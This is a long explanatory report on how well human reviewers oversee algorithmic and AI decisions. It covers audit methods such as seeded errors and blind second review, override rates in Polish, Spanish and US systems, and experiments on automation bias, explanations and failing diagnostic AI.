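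A log of what the reviewer opened is more informative. In Lijo's experiment, reviewers corrected the wrong figure every time they looked up a line that exposed it, and all 16 missed errors came from reviews where they hadn't looked up such a line. People are less consistent. The radiologists missed cancers in images they had open, so a log of a person's review is better evidence that a check didn't happen than that it did.

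### Worse checking in a safer system

Harm can fall even when reviewers catch a smaller share of errors, as the earlier calculation with the radiologists' miss rates showed. If a machine's error rate falls from 10% to 1% and its reviewers' catch rate falls from 70% to 30%, undetected errors fall from 3% of decisions to 0.7%. Even with no reviewer, the new machine would be safer than the old one was with good reviewers, since errors would affect 1% of decisions rather than 3%.

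The office's own records would make the improvement look larger than it is, because management sees only the errors that reviewers catch. Those fall from 7% of decisions to 0.3%, a factor of 23, while the errors that reach the public fall by a factor of about four.

A reviewer's catch rate can fall even when she is checking as much as she should. Lijo models a reviewer who weighs the time spent checking against the time lost to a missed error, and stops when further checking is expected to take more time than it saves. In his example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, and a missed error wastes 600 minutes. The best policy leaves errors in 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%, of outputs, whether the machine errs 10% of the time or 2%. Her catch rate therefore falls from about 92% to 58% as the machine improves. In this model, a better machine saves the reviewer time,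 but the public sees fewer errors only once the machine's own error rate drops below 0.85%.

Percentages of undetected errors leave out several things that matter:

- **Volume.** If the office uses the better machine to make 5,000 decisions instead of 1,000, undetected errors rise from 30 to 35.
- **Severity.** The 3% and the 0.7% count a misspelt name and a child left in danger as one error each. If the remaining errors include a rare catastrophic one that the old reviewers would have caught, the new system may be worse.
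- **Repetition.** A faulty rule can wrong the same kind of applicant thousands of times. A reviewer who notices it in one case out of ten and gets the rule changed does more good than one who quietly corrects half of the cases.

They also leave out what happens when the machine fails or meets unfamiliar work. Gan and Gan simulate an organisation that chooses how much human skill to maintain alongside an automated checker. With the best checker, the organisation catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works but only 21.5% when it first fails. With the weakest, the figures are 86.8% and 75.0%. The simulation relies on assumed costs, but it shows how average performance can hide a lack of human skill to fall back on.

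### Tests an auditor can run

Langer and colleagues contrast checklists with tests of what reviewers actually do as ways to examine oversight. A checklist might cover whether someone has warned the reviewers about automation bias, or whether there is a stop button. Completing it takes little effort, but an office can satisfy every item and still catch no errors. Testing gives better evidence but requires specialists and time, and someone has to decide whether to repeat it whenever the system or the staff changes. They suggest using tests where a checklist leaves the answer unclear.

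| Test | What the auditor does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | Plants known mistakes among ordinary cases | Catch rate for mistakes of that kind |
| Blind second review | Has someone else decide the same cases without seeing the recommendation or the first decision | Disagreement between independent judgements |
| Time logs | Records how long reviewers spend and what they open | Whether a proper review was possible |
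| Random variation of the advice | Changes or withholds the recommendation | Its influence on decisions |
| Sampling of agreements and overrides | Re-examines some of each | Missed errors and false alarms |

Seeded errors give the most direct estimate of the catch rate. *Human review*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, lists a version called "mystery shopping" as an option, in which the organisation supplies deliberately misleading information. Someone must remove the planted errors before they affect anyone. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, also suggest replaying real past cases. Reviewers with plenty of time establish the right answer, and the auditor then compares it with what staff catch under their normal workload.

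The result depends heavily on which errors the auditor plants. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), AI systems searched scientific papers for inserted mistakes, and nearly all found more when the mistakes were more blatant. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors, seven of which no system found, and all the systems struggled with omissions. It is unknown how closely planted errors resemble natural ones. Planting many errors also makes people better at finding them, simply because errors are then more common. Planting few is more realistic but gives an imprecise estimate. If reviewers catch 21 of 30, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 85%.

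Blind second review uses real cases, so it can reveal mistakes that nobody thought to plant. It requires a full extra review, and the auditor still has to find out who is right when the two reviewers disagree. Even if they agree, both may have relied on the same faulty reference material. The raw agreement rate is also nearly useless when approvals are common, because two people who each approved 97% of files at random would agree on about 94% of them.

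An auditor has to sample approvals as well as overrides, because every error the reviewer missed is among the approvals. Overrides can reveal only the errors the reviewer caught and the sound outputs the reviewer wrongly rejected. Auditors are still likely to look at overrides first, since there are few of them and they often come with reasons. The ICO expects organisations to log overrides.

Suppose an auditor re-examines all 30 overrides from 1,000 decisions and finds that 20 were justified. She then checks 100 of the 970 approvals and finds one error, which suggests about ten errors among all the approvals. On that estimate, the human reviewer caught 20 of about 30 errors, or 67%. But one error in a sample of 100 is weak evidence, and the true catch rate could plausibly be anything from about 30% to 95%. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of approvals are wrong, she would have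 to check about 300 of them and find no errors.

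## How often do officials and professionals overrule algorithms?

Few agencies publish how often their staff overrule an algorithm. Those that do usually give only the share of recommendations changed, which is weak evidence of whether staff should have changed more. The rates vary widely. Polish job-centre staff changed fewer than 1% of an algorithm's classifications, while judges in the United States regularly depart from risk scores.

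Override rates are at the low end in three European systems. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by the sociologists Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, takes the Polish figure from labour ministry statistics. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) cites a 2014 study for the figure on VioGén, which Spanish police use in domestic violence cases. The figure for RisCanvi, a tool used in Catalan prisons, is an estimate an official gave to a reporter for AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*.

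| System | Reviewer's formal power | Recommendations changed | Date of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiling of the unemployed, Poland | A counsellor could change the profile but had to write down why | 0.58% | Ministry data, 2015 |
| VioGén, Spain | A police officer could raise the risk score | About 5% | Study from 2014 |
| RisCanvi, Catalonia | A "validator" could set a different risk level | 5% or fewer | Estimate, about 11 years after the tool's launch in 2009 |

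### Polish job centres

From 2014, counsellors at Polish job centres interviewed each unemployed person to complete a 24-question form. Software answered eight of the questions from existing records, added up points for all the answers and put the person in one of three profiles. People in the third profile, about a third of the unemployed, lost access to nearly all the regular help. They had no right of appeal, so the counsellor was their main protection against a bad classification.

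Nearly half of the counsellors (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once, but many of them may have done so only once or twice. The average counsellor was responsible for 234 people in 2014. If she profiled each of them once and changed 0.58% of the results, she would make one or two changes in total. Later work by the same researchers puts the share of corrections below 4%.

Confidence in the tool doesn't explain well how rarely staff change its profiles. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) cites an official evaluation in which 44% of job-centre staff called the tool useless in their everyday work. One would expect staff with that opinion to change more than one profile in 170, although a useless tool might still produce acceptable profiles.

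A better explanation is that changing a profile took more effort than accepting it and could bring scrutiny. Counsellors had to type a justification for any change, which the ministry could inspect, but they could accept the profile without explanation. The software also displayed a warning, highlighted in green, that it registered every change.

The counsellors were also short of time. In one understaffed office, interviews took about seven minutes and counsellors processed 60 to 70 people a day. Nationally, the average interview took 5.2 minutes in December 2014, and in 2015, 69% took four minutes or less. Four minutes allows 15 seconds for each of the 16 questions the counsellor had to answer. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska infer that counsellors did not actually ask some of them.

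But the 0.58% leaves out a lot of human influence, because counsellors could affect the result before the software calculated it. The form had 22 possible answers for why a person had difficulty taking up work, and none covered homelessness or a criminal record. One counsellor said she ticked "too much competition" if an employer would object to the lack of an address, and poor job-search and self-presentation skills if the problem was hygiene. Another approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. GISWatch reports that some staff adjusted profiles to suit what the unemployed person wanted.

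A counsellor who picked answers to get the profile she had in mind overruled the algorithm, but the ministry counted this as agreement in its statistics. The true rate of disagreement was therefore higher than 0.58%, and nobody knows by how much. This hidden discretion wasn't necessarily good oversight, because the unemployed couldn't see which answers the counsellor had ticked and so couldn't correct her if she had wrongly assumed they didn't want to work.

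It is also unclear what would have counted as a wrong profile. The ministry had tuned the formula to divide people among the three profiles in preset proportions, without estimating anyone's chances of finding a job. A counsellor could think a profile was unfair or unhelpful, but she had no prediction to check against what happened later. The government abandoned the system in 2019, after the Constitutional Court ruled against the law behind it.

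### Police and prisons in Spain

VioGén predicts the risk of further violence to a woman who has reported abuse. A police officer asks her a series of questions, and the software rates her risk from none to extreme. The rating determines how the police protect her. At the lowest levels, they check on her discreetly from time to time, and at the highest they give her an alarm button.

AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes officers as able to raise the score by hand. If they could not lower it, the 95% of scores left unchanged would include any that officers thought too high. Eticas also gives the figure first as 95% of scores and then as 95% of officers, which is a different claim. In Poland, for example, about half the counsellors had changed a profile, even though more than 99% of profiles were left unchanged.

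Journalists have reported cases in which police accepted an algorithm's risk score and a woman was later killed. In 2022, Madrid police accepted a low score for Lobna Hemid and sent her home without further protection, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). The authorities released her husband the next day, and he killed her seven weeks later. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* describes another woman's death. These cases show how much can depend on an officer's decision to accept a score, but not how often an attentive officer would have judged the risk better.

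According to Spanish interior ministry figures quoted in Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024), about 14% of women whom the software rated at low risk later reported further harm, as did about 8% of those rated at negligible risk. If officers raised five of every 100 low scores, even with perfect foresight they could reach only five of the 14 women who would be harmed again.

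But a low score may have been correct even if the woman was later harmed, because a 14% chance of further harm may be roughly what "low" means on this scale. Without perfect foresight, the police could have raised the scores of all 14 women only by raising all 100, and they had about 92,000 cases. An officer could correct a wrong score only if the officer had information suggesting that this woman's risk was higher, and nobody has published how often officers have such information.

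The officers may also have been right to rely on the software in general. The Star, carrying reporting by *The New York Times*, credits VioGén with an overall reduction in repeat attacks. But Eticas cites a suggestion that officers question the score less when their workload rises, which would be hard to justify on the merits of the cases. The 95% figure is also old, and the current rate may be quite different because the government announced a major overhaul in January 2025, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

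In Catalan prisons, psychologists, social workers and other staff rate an inmate on up to 43 items, and the RisCanvi software returns a low, medium or high risk of reoffending. About 100 of the tool's 750 daily users are validators, who decide whether the risk level fits the information their colleagues entered. Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, told AlgorithmWatch that the validators' decision matched the algorithm's "in 95% of cases, if not more".

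This agreement could be reasonable. Carlos Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied RisCanvi for years, says the tool is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient. If the validators can't predict better than the tool, more overrides would mostly make its results less consistent.

The tool does miss a lot, though. An official audit, Dribia's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), found that the full version had not given a high rating to 81% of the inmates who reoffended, or to 72% of those who reoffended violently. The audit counts a medium rating as a miss. An official report from 2014 counted medium and high ratings together, and found that an earlier version flagged 77% of the inmates who reoffended, but also 43% of those who did not. The versions and the data differ, but much of the contrast probably comes from how each report treated "medium". A validator also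 can't say whether a medium rating is wrong until someone decides what it should mean.

Judges receive the risk level only indirectly. Prison staff use it to support their written evaluations, which judges consider when they rule on parole (Singh and Castillo, 2026, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*). A judge who agrees with the staff may therefore be agreeing with the risk level a second time, so the number of people who approved a decision can overstate the number of independent checks.

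Prisons elsewhere in Spain use a formula from 1993 with ten risk factors to help decide on temporary releases. The formula rates foreign prisoners without local ties as high risk even if they have no other risk factor. Courts cited it in more than 200 rulings in 2024, according to Civio's *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* (2025). Judges can cite the formula without following it, so this count doesn't show how often they followed it.

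*El Estado algorítmico*, a legal study of VioGén and RisCanvi, concludes that human oversight is ineffective in practice. That may well be true, but the study relies on legal sources, technical assessments and institutional documents. A sample of cases in which the score was wrong and staff had the information to notice would make the conclusion much stronger.

### A few seconds per case

Some review times are so short that they alone suggest the review was nominal. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), a ProPublica investigation, describes PxDx, a system that the American health insurer Cigna used to compare the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and treatments it accepted for that diagnosis. The system passed mismatches to a doctor, who could reject them in batches. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000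 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, compared with 50,000 hours if each claim had taken ten minutes.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. Matching a diagnosis code to a procedure code may require no medical judgement, in which case the doctor's approval adds nothing to the match. If judgement is necessary, 1.2 seconds is too little time to exercise it.

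The +972 Magazine investigation *'Lavender'* (2024) relies on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man, even though they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said its information systems are only tools for analysts, who must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions.

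These accounts contradict each other, and no public log settles which is correct. If the officers' account is true, what they checked was an even bigger problem than how little time they spent checking. Confirming that someone is a man catches the errors in which the system has marked a woman, but it can't catch those in which the system has mistaken a male civilian for a fighter, however long the check takes.

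### When disagreeing takes more work

Many offices require more work from a reviewer who disagrees with the algorithm than from one who agrees. Polish counsellors had to justify changes, and Allegheny supervisors must give written reasons for closing a high-scoring case. *The Guardian* reported in 2024 that UK Home Office officials using a tool that recommends action in immigration enforcement cases had to explain in writing when they rejected a recommendation, but not when they accepted one.

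A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a reviewer has two options, to accept or to override, and thinks there is a probability *q* that the recommendation is wrong. Let *L* be how much she minds making a wrong decision, and *k* how much she minds the extra work of an override. Accepting has an expected cost of *qL*. Overriding has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*L* + *k*. She will override only if

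*q* > 1/2 + *k*/(2*L*).

If the paperwork bothers her half as much as a wrong decision would, she will override the system only if she is more than 75% sure it is wrong. If it bothers her just as much, she will never override. *L* is probably small where nobody tells her how her cases turn out, so even a short form can then have a large effect. Fear of blame for an unsuccessful override would have the same effect as a larger *k*.

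Such a rule also discourages checking. A reviewer who knows she won't override unless she is nearly certain has little to gain from reading a file that will probably leave her only 60% sure.

Requiring reviewers to give reasons for overrides can be useful because it gives auditors something to examine. If most of the recommendations they override are sound, the requirement could also improve decisions by making reviewers hesitate.

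The rules can also favour one kind of correction over another. Training materials for Polish counsellors said they could change a profile when an unemployed person's attitude didn't seem to match his answers. This encouraged counsellors to act on suspicion of the person, but not of the formula.

### Allegheny's faulty scores

The best field evidence that reviewers can catch a machine's errors comes from the Allegheny hotline, where a technical fault caused the screening tool to display some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out the correct scores and compared them with the scores staff saw and the decisions staff made.

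The staff followed wrong scores less often than right ones, even when going against a score required a supervisor's approval. So they were using information that the displayed score didn't reflect, rather than simply deferring to it.

The Associated Press reported in 2022 that hotline staff disagreed with the tool's scores about a third of the time overall. Their response to the fault makes it unlikely that they were overriding scores at random.

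However, the fault was that the tool had miscalculated some of its inputs, and staff could look up the family's records and hear the caller's account. They might do worse when the inputs are correct but the model gives them the wrong weight. Staff also followed some of the faulty scores. The "correct" score was only the one the model should have produced, and it could still have been a poor guide to whether a child was safe.

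Staff admitted to Kawakami and colleagues that they sometimes followed a score against their own judgment. This is consistent with the fault study, because people can defer too much in some cases and still notice many of the scores that don't fit what they know.

### Judges who overrule often

American judges have far more freedom than hotline staff to ignore a score. In many courts, a risk assessment estimates whether a defendant will miss a hearing or commit another crime, and the judge decides whether to release them before trial. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews studies from several jurisdictions and finds that judges often override recommendations to release defendants, which increases the number of people in jail.

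Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that Kentucky judges making bail decisions were more likely to override lenient recommendations for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Green cites other studies with the same pattern and concludes that human discretion can add bias to a decision instead of removing it.

Mistaken overrides are hard to identify because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) address this problem by comparing judges who handle similar cases but release different numbers of people. They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

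Green says people's judgements about when to depart from an algorithm are typically wrong. This fits most of the judges, but not the best tenth or the Allegheny staff, whose success he mentions as contrary evidence. The better judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to vivid recent events.

Some overrides also count as failures only because researchers and judges want different things. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac examined sentencing in Virginia, where risk scores were meant to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. They found no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending. One reason was that judges were lenient towards young defendants, who tend to score as high risk. Courts have long given young people lighter sentences because they consider them less to blame.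 The judges gave this more weight than the risk of reoffending, which they may have assessed correctly.

This explanation can justify leniency towards the young, but not treating Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. And a judge can't defend jailing a low-risk defendant by appealing to another aim unless she can say what that aim is.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct test so far, a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether the judge saw a risk assessment. Giving the judge the assessment had little overall effect on decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. A judge with full power to overrule a risk tool can therefore decide much as they would without it. This is clearly not rubber-stamping, but it means the public gets little benefit from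 the tool.

### Two ways to fail

Reviewers can fail by agreeing without really checking, or by checking and then replacing a sound recommendation with a worse decision. An office can do both if its staff approve most files unread and reject a few for bad reasons. More overrides would help with the first problem only if they were better than those of most judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues.

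Professional status alone doesn't determine whether people defer to an algorithm too little or too much. Judges often resist risk scores, but Cigna's doctors apparently rejected whole batches of claims. According to Green, police officers in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were.

Working conditions seem to explain more about how often reviewers overrule algorithms. Wagner and colleagues (2025) suggest asking which options reviewers have, what data they see, whether they have enough time, and what accountability and liability they face. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) groups the influences on Polish frontline staff into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

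Unexamined agreement is most plausible where reviewers have seconds or minutes for each case and where disagreeing takes extra work or attracts scrutiny. The Polish job centres had all of these conditions. Harmful overrides seem more common where reviewers can depart from the advice freely, have strong habits of their own and rarely learn that a particular departure was a mistake, as in many courtrooms. These comparisons span different countries, professions and tools, so they can't isolate the effect of any one condition. A ministry could learn more by changing one condition, such as the requirement for a written justification, in some randomly chosen offices.

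Good overrides seem to depend on the reviewer knowing something relevant that the system doesn't. The better judges apparently had such knowledge, as did the Allegheny staff who had listened to the caller. But knowledge is not enough if the office makes it awkward to use. Polish counsellors also knew things the form left out, such as that a man was homeless, and some of them ticked a false answer about competition instead of openly changing his profile.

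## Do reviewers catch the machine's errors in experiments?

In experiments, researchers know which of the machine's answers are wrong, often because they planted the errors. They can therefore measure how many errors people catch, which is rarely possible with field records. Participants usually catch some errors and miss many, and they also change some correct answers.

Ben Green and Yiling Chen published influential early experiments on this in 2019. They proposed three tests, which *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) lists. People should predict more accurately with the algorithm than without it, judge its accuracy and their own well enough to know how far to rely on it, and use it without bias by race, gender or similar traits. Green and Chen then gave online participants a risk score to help them make predictions about criminal defendants and loan applicants. The score generally made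 the predictions more accurate. But participants could not judge how accurate the score was, or how accurate they were themselves, and they did not adjust their reliance to its performance, so they lacked the judgement needed to oversee it.

### More willing to use the model, and less accurate with it

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people, more than half of them students at ETH Zurich, to predict how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. Each participant made 20 predictions from profiles listing nine facts about a student. Before each set of five, participants chose whether to take advice from a statistical model or from another person. They knew that the two sources were equally accurate on average, and the two gave almost identical numbers. One group had to submit the advice unchanged, while the other could change it.

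Participants who could not change the advice chose the model 66% of the time. Those who could change it chose the model 7 percentage points more often, and they were more confident in the predictions they submitted. But their predictions were slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles compared with 17.4 for the group that could not change the advice.

Both results can be true because they concern different steps. Being able to correct the model made people more willing to choose it, and their corrections then made its numbers less accurate on average. Choosing the model more often couldn't make up for this, because the model was no better than the human adviser. It might with a better model, but if participants chose and adjusted as they did here, the model would have to be about 8.6 percentiles more accurate than the human adviser (0.6 divided by 0.07) to offset the loss.

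These participants changed 63% of the recommendations, so they were not rubber-stamping. But they changed the worst recommendations, those at least 26 percentiles off, slightly less often than the others (60% compared with 64%), and by smaller amounts. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the participants failed as an "emergency brake".

That is a little harsh, because participants had only the nine facts that the model had already used. They could not have known from the screen that a student with an unpromising profile had done brilliantly. The experiment is good evidence that people struggle to improve on a model when they have no information of their own, but weaker evidence about someone like an Allegheny screener, who has spoken to the caller.

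### Overseeing a biased system

Lawmakers often want a human reviewer to prevent discrimination as well as mistakes. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination, using 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Most of the researchers worked at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

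Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed addition and played a game in which they could return borrowed money. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had done more sums or returned more money. Some decided alone, while others had advice from either a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" model that used both and gave better grades to men and Germans. The researchers told users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

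The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to choose women over comparable men. That preference disappeared with the fair model, and with the generic model they preferred men. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italians. With the fair model, Germans still tended to prefer Germans, and Italians still tended to prefer Italians.

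Yet these reviewers did not defer much. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion (reluctance to follow an algorithm), not automation bias. But a small influence in the same direction on every choice can still change who gets hired overall, even if no individual reviewer looks deferential. An auditor who checked only how often reviewers overrode the model could easily miss this.

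The result is harder to interpret because most participants would have earned more by following either model than they did by choosing for themselves, and nobody earned anything for being fair. Some may have understood the warning but preferred the money. People face similar pressures at work, though. The researchers later interviewed 13 participants, who saw their role as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

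In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues also found that biased recommendations from a language model changed people's decisions about job candidates.

### Do explanations help people disagree?

In several experiments, giving reviewers a written explanation of the machine's answer mostly made them agree with it more. The explanation should have helped them catch errors if they were missing them because they couldn't see how the machine reached its answer.

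*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known of these experiments, led from Harvard Business School. In it, 228 evaluators screened 48 entries to a competition for social ventures. Some worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject the entry, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. The researchers compared the evaluators' decisions with an expert panel's.

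This 2025 version of the paper reported that both groups with AI did better than the group without it. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that in the revised version, only the bare recommendation improved decisions. Evaluators who also saw a rationale complied more but decided no better than those without AI. They were especially likely to follow advice to reject an entry, so they turned down more entries that the experts would have advanced. The 2025 version also raised the concern about rejections, so that result seems more secure than the overall comparison.

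Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology firm's summary of the study, reports that evaluators who saw the AI's recommendation agreed with it about 75% of the time, with or without a rationale. Those who never saw it would have agreed 54% of the time. If these figures are right, most of the deference came from the recommendation itself, and the rationale mattered mainly when the AI recommended rejection. The study also counts disagreement with a few experts as an "error", and those experts may have misjudged which ventures would succeed.

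In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 online participants to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. The correct answers were known. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 70% of cases. Some also saw its explanation, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

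Explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. Participants who saw a neutral explanation followed the AI more often than those who saw only its prediction. Much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, though this breakdown was exploratory and needs repeating. The extremely persuasive style increased reliance less, perhaps because participants found it unconvincing. A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which Marusich and colleagues cite, also found that explanations often don't improve decisions any more than the prediction alone does.

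One reason may be that people read the explanation instead of checking the case. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking while people considered suggested changes to a shift plan. When explanations were on the screen, people looked more at them and less at the plan. They liked having the explanations but did not accept significantly more or fewer suggestions.

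Two medical experiments suggest the opposite. In one, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists were asked to diagnose 20 published cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI, and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only the diagnosis.

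Part of that advantage probably came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of the cases when it produced step-by-step reasoning and in 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis. When the researchers looked only at cases where all the formats were right or all were wrong, they found no significant benefit from the reasoning. But this comparison leaves out the cases where AI could have made the most difference, and a separate analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct still favoured the reasoning. The radiologists were no better at rejecting bad advice when they saw the reasoning. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, they followed the advice 30.4% of the time with the reasoning and 30.6% of the time with a bare diagnosis. With a third format, a list of five possible diagnoses, they followed the top suggestion 80% of the time when it and its explanation were wrong.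 These rates come from only a few cases, since GPT-4 got four of the 20 wrong with step-by-step reasoning.

In the other experiment, 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma more accurately when an AI system explained its predictions than when it gave predictions alone, according to *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024). The gain did not depend on experience. Explanations may have helped the dermatologists but not the venture evaluators because a dermatologist can compare an explanation with the image, while an evaluator reading a fluent argument about a venture's prospects has much less to compare it with.

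The reader's expertise also seems to matter. Xu and colleagues tested explanations of skin diagnoses on laypeople and primary care physicians. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports their finding that, with explanations, laypeople showed more automation bias, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

### Doctors with wrong advice

Experienced reviewers catch more of the machine's errors, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the other 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced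 radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Training in AI may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which physicians could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. Those offered suggestions with errors in three of six cases scored 73.3%, while those offered error-free suggestions scored 84.9%, according to the newsletter writer Patel. This comparison doesn't include physicians working without suggestions, so some of the gap may reflect how much the error-free suggestions helped.

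Wrong advice can do harm even when an AI system is useful overall. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, doctors graded deposits in neck arteries from written reports. With a language model's help, junior doctors made their most common mistake 21 times instead of 88. But in 33 of 800 readings, they were right without the model and wrong with it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes a similar mix of benefit and harm among 46 physicians who assess skin conditions.

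Doctors can also ignore a machine that is right. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* had five cardiologists read 200 heart scans, half of which showed a severely narrowed valve. Without AI, they misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases. The AI flagged every severe case, but the cardiologists' misdiagnosis rate fell only slightly when they could see its results. Most of their errors involved one hard-to-recognise form of the disease, and they kept making them even when the AI showed them the right diagnosis.

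### When the machine gets steadily worse

In most of these experiments, the machine's error rate stayed roughly constant. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, studied what happens when a good system breaks down. They asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They call the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students.

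The researchers told participants that an AI system would advise them and that it had been 96% accurate in testing. They edited its advice so that it was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. During the last ten, they also showed a visualisation from a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong. Half the participants saw the advice before answering. The others had to classify each recording first and could revise their answer after seeing the advice.

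Participants' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. The advice on the last ten was always wrong, so they caught 58% of the errors, compared with the 50% they would have caught by guessing at random.

The participants who judged first could still hear the difference, since their initial answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning. On balance, they must have given up correct answers after seeing wrong advice. Judging first did not protect them, as they caught 52% of the final errors, while participants who saw the advice first caught 65%. That gap could be due to chance, since each group had only 24 people. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published spread of scores, runs from about −2 to 27 percentage points.

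Other researchers have found the opposite. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that wrong advice harmed people's judgements of criminal defendants more when the people judging saw it before deciding. Xu, quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, reports the same pattern among laypeople and physicians.

Few of Schlicker's participants noticed the breakdown. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did so when asked directly about changes. In the group that judged first, confidence in their own answers dropped sooner than trust in the machine. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

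The trial took place in a laboratory, without a patient to examine or a history to read. The recordings became less reliable in the same order for everyone, so tiredness could have contributed, although this is less likely because the accuracy of the initial answers stayed steady. The collapse was also extreme, whereas a real system might fail only for some patients, which could be much harder to notice.

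At every stage of the trial, participants working with the AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. That was the AI at the start, when it would have scored 90%, and the participants later on.

### When do people add accuracy?

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of people alone or AI alone.

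The results behind the average varied widely between tasks. People and AI together tended to beat either alone when the people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Combinations also did better at creating content, such as text or images, than at making decisions, although only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks. Reviewers who approve recommendations are making decisions, the type of task where the losses appeared.

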